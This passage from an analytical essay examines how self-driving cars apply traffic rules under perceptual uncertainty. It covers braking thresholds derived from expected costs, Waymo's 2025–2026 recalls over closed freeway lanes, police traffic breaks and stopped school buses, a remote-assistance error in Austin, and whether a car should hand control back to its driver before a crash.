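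Recognising an officer's gesture takes even more inference. Since the gesture overrides a traffic light, the car needs a predicate such as "an officer is directing this car through the junction". The software has to detect a person, infer that the person is an officer and not a pedestrian waving to a friend, recognise the gesture, work out that it is meant for this car, and judge that it still applies. If each judgement were right 97% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right only 86% of the time.

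In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan notes that the car may lose sight of an officer who is diverting traffic, or the diversion may lead to a highway that the car is not allowed to use. Hogan thinks people handle such situations because driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. That seems right, but an engineer still has to decide what the car does when it has misread the social situation.

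### How sure the car has to be

A rule's condition is either true or false, but perception software produces probabilities, such as a 98% chance that an object ahead is a pedestrian. To apply the rule "brake for pedestrians", the car needs a threshold above which it treats an object as a pedestrian. A threshold of 98% would be reckless, because the car would drive on towards an object that was 97% likely to be a person.

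A better threshold takes account of what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the object is a person, M the cost of failing to brake for a person, and F the cost of braking hard for nothing. Braking has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged, when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M).

Suppose F is 1 and M is 1,000. This ratio would be right if one unnecessary hard stop in 1,000 caused a rear-end crash as bad as hitting a person, and nothing else mattered. The threshold is then about 0.1%. Now suppose a fleet meets 1,000 objects that each have a 98% chance of being a person, 10,000 that each have a 1% chance and 100,000 that each have a 0.01% chance. Assume that these probabilities are accurate and that a car hits anyone it does not brake for.

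| Brake if the probability is above | Unnecessary stops | People missed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0 | 1,090 | 1,090,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 110 | 110,020 |
| 0.1% | 9,920 | 10 | 19,920 |
| 0% | 109,910 | 0 | 109,910 |

The 0.1% threshold has the lowest total loss, but the fleet still makes almost 10,000 unnecessary stops and misses ten people. If M were 100,000, braking for every object would be better. The traffic code doesn't assign a loss to either kind of error. An engineer chose the percentage that turned "give way to pedestrians" into "give way to anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being a pedestrian".

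Besides braking hard or carrying on, a real car can slow gently while it gathers more readings, which does little harm if the object turns out to be a bin. Waiting for more readings before slowing at all is riskier. Software that checks the scene ten times a second and wrongly reports a person in one check out of 10,000 would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three reports in a row would eliminate nearly all of these false alarms if the errors were independent, but the car would start braking 0.2 seconds later, or about 3 metres further on at 50 km/h.

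But errors often aren't independent. The vision system that Koopman described missed people in high-visibility vests throughout long stretches of video, so checking again with the same system would not have helped.

The threshold also depends on what the rule tells the car to do. If an officer seems to be signalling "stop", stopping unnecessarily is the less serious mistake, so a small probability is enough to justify stopping. If the officer seems to be waving the car through a red light, waiting unnecessarily is the less serious mistake. Suppose that wrongly entering the junction is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly waiting. The car should then go only if it is more than 99.9% sure, and the chain of five judgements reached only 86%. A cautious car would therefore stay at the light, which would be safe in one sense but would block the junction.

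### Why Gerdes and Thornton use broad classes

A car that tried to minimise injuries would need to recognise far more than a car that tried to avoid collisions. Gerdes and Thornton show how different a car's information is from a person's by comparing a human view of a street lined with parked cars to a laser scanner's view of a street. They see little value in calculating in detail what a crash would do to an object if the software may be wrong about what the object is.

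Suppose a model estimates that a pedestrian hit at a certain speed has a 34% chance of serious injury, but the probability that the object is a pedestrian and not a bin could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The overall chance of a serious injury is then between 20% and 31%, so refining the 34% to 34.2% would add nothing useful.

Broad classes also make some mistakes harmless. Gerdes and Thornton's first rule protects pedestrians and cyclists equally, so mistaking someone pushing a bicycle for a cyclist doesn't change how the car behaves, though mistaking a person for a bin is still dangerous.

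The classes in Gerdes and Thornton's scheme work for rules about collisions, but traffic law sometimes requires finer distinctions. The scheme puts a police officer on foot, a person who moves with difficulty and all other pedestrians in one class. Under Dutch law, a driver must obey the officer and give way to the person who moves with difficulty, but has no such general duty to other pedestrians.

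### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have had repeated trouble with freeway construction zones. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo described these events in a recall notice to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

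According to that notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. In the Phoenix incidents, the cars failed to recognise the zone. For the Bay Area, the notice doesn't specify how many cars had each problem.

Waymo's software update addressed both causes. It improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The last change is a graded response to uncertainty, since the car no longer has to be sure it is in a construction zone before it slows down. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

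The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

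The patrol was conducting a traffic break. Hogan explains that patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass, usually to give crews time to clear debris or an accident. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. No sign or road marking tells drivers what to do during a traffic break, so they have to infer it from the way the officers drive. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway.

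California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the company must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return.

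Detecting and responding can fail separately. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, in which a car on a faster road might detect a lane too flooded to cross but slow down without stopping, a problem that better perception alone would not fix.

ABC News and Potter report what the car did during the traffic break but not why. Three faults could explain it, and each would need a different repair. The software may have failed to recognise the patrol cars, which would be a fault in perception. It may have recognised them but treated them as slow vehicles to overtake, which would be a fault in how the car ranked or learned its responses. Or it may have had no concept of a traffic break, in which case a rule was missing.

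Waymo issued two recalls on 20 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo temporarily kept its cars off freeways, which is a crude but reliable remedy because the cars no longer have to recognise a closed freeway lane. It was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had dealt with that problem in a software update before filing the notice. Restricting routes would not have solved it, because an officer can direct traffic on any street.

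### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. The rule is clear, and flashing red lights and extended stop arms show when it applies. Yet Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December.

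In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to an interaction between two parts of its software. The cars already had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus then calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions.

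The car had already begun to yield to the bus, so the published cause was not a failure to see it. A change in prediction made the duty not to obstruct seem to apply, and the software ranked that duty above the duty to stay stopped. Waymo responded by reversing the order. A written ranking of rules would have made the mistake easy to spot and correct, once someone had thought to compare the two duties.

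The case is hard to use as evidence against either written rules or machine learning, because Waymo's notice does not specify whether engineers had set the faulty priority by hand or the software had learned it. The case does show why testing rules one at a time is not enough. The features for priority vehicles had been in the software before August, and the fault appeared only when another component changed.

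The fix reached every affected car by 17 November 2025, but violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then continued while a student was crossing the street.

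NHTSA has yet to determine what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That may mean later changes worked, but violations could also have gone unrecorded or uncited.

### Waymo's overall safety record

These failures are rare compared with the amount of driving. According to Potter, Waymo claims that its cars have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers, over their driverless miles. Even allowing for Waymo's interest in the result, this is strong evidence that its cars prevent many injuries.

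But crash rates do not measure how well a car obeys a particular rule. A car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still be worse at recognising a lane occupied by construction workers. Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-lane incidents or in those behind the first school-bus recall, so none of them raised its crash rate.

Comparing the closed-lane incidents with the total number of rides is also misleading, because most rides would never go near a closed freeway lane. If the cars gave half a million rides a week, the 11 incidents in about six weeks would come to roughly one for every quarter of a million rides. A fairer measure would divide the incidents by the number of closed lanes the cars encountered.

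California's order seems proportionate because it stopped the driving that had repeatedly gone wrong and let the cars keep driving on city streets, where most of their safety record comes from.

### Asking a person elsewhere

When the software cannot tell whether a rule's condition is met, the car can send a question to a person. One such request went wrong in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the first school-bus recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

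An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo.

In this case a person judged whether the bus's signals were active, and got it wrong. The NTSB's account does not give the software's own estimate, but an example shows why it matters. Suppose the software was 90% sure that the signals were active, and that agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", there would still be a 16% chance that the signals were active. If passing a bus with active signals is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for one with inactive signals, the car should pass only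 when that chance is below about 0.1%, which would take a "No" from three independent agents. It would usually do better to wait for the bus to leave.

The NTSB uses a definition from SAE International, an engineering standards body, in which remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car. That person can identify an object for the car but does not drive it. Waymo classes its system as SAE Level 4, which means that within its permitted area the car must handle every safety-critical task and reach a safe stop without anyone taking over.

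Remote advice is also too slow for an emergency. If an agent took ten seconds to reply, a car travelling at 65 mph would cover about 290 metres. The car in Austin could wait because it had already stopped, but stopping on a freeway to ask a question is dangerous. Waymo's June remedy for construction zones included more remote assistance for cars that had already entered one, which may help them get out but cannot replace recognising the cones in time.

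### Returning control before a crash

Some automated cars have a person in the driver's seat who could in principle take over. Gerdes and Thornton wrote in 2016 that every autonomous vehicle they knew of had an emergency switch, or "big red button", that returned control to the driver. They asked whether it would be ethical for a car to return control when it predicted an imminent collision.

Gerdes and Thornton leave open whether the person or the car should have final authority. The car can sense in every direction and probably detects objects better in the dark, while a person can draw on experience to interpret an unusual scene. But that person may have been doing something else and have no time to understand the situation. Commercial aircraft offer no settled precedent, they note, because some designs give final authority to the pilot and others to the automation. Gerdes and Thornton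 expect the answer for cars to depend on whether society comes to see cars as better tools or as robots responsible for their own actions.

The case against a last-second handover is stronger than this suggests. A driver who may need up to 40 seconds to become fully aware of the road again can do little in two seconds. Handing her control would deprive the car of its best chance to brake and might leave her with the blame. The maker might prefer this arrangement for legal reasons, but probably no one else would.

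A driver who takes control on her own initiative may have seen that the object the software classified as a bin is a child, or she may be about to steer into a car in her blind spot. Braking for nothing is usually much less harmful than driving into someone, which suggests a partial answer to when the car should defer to her. It should let her brake at any time, but require stronger grounds before letting her cancel its own emergency braking.
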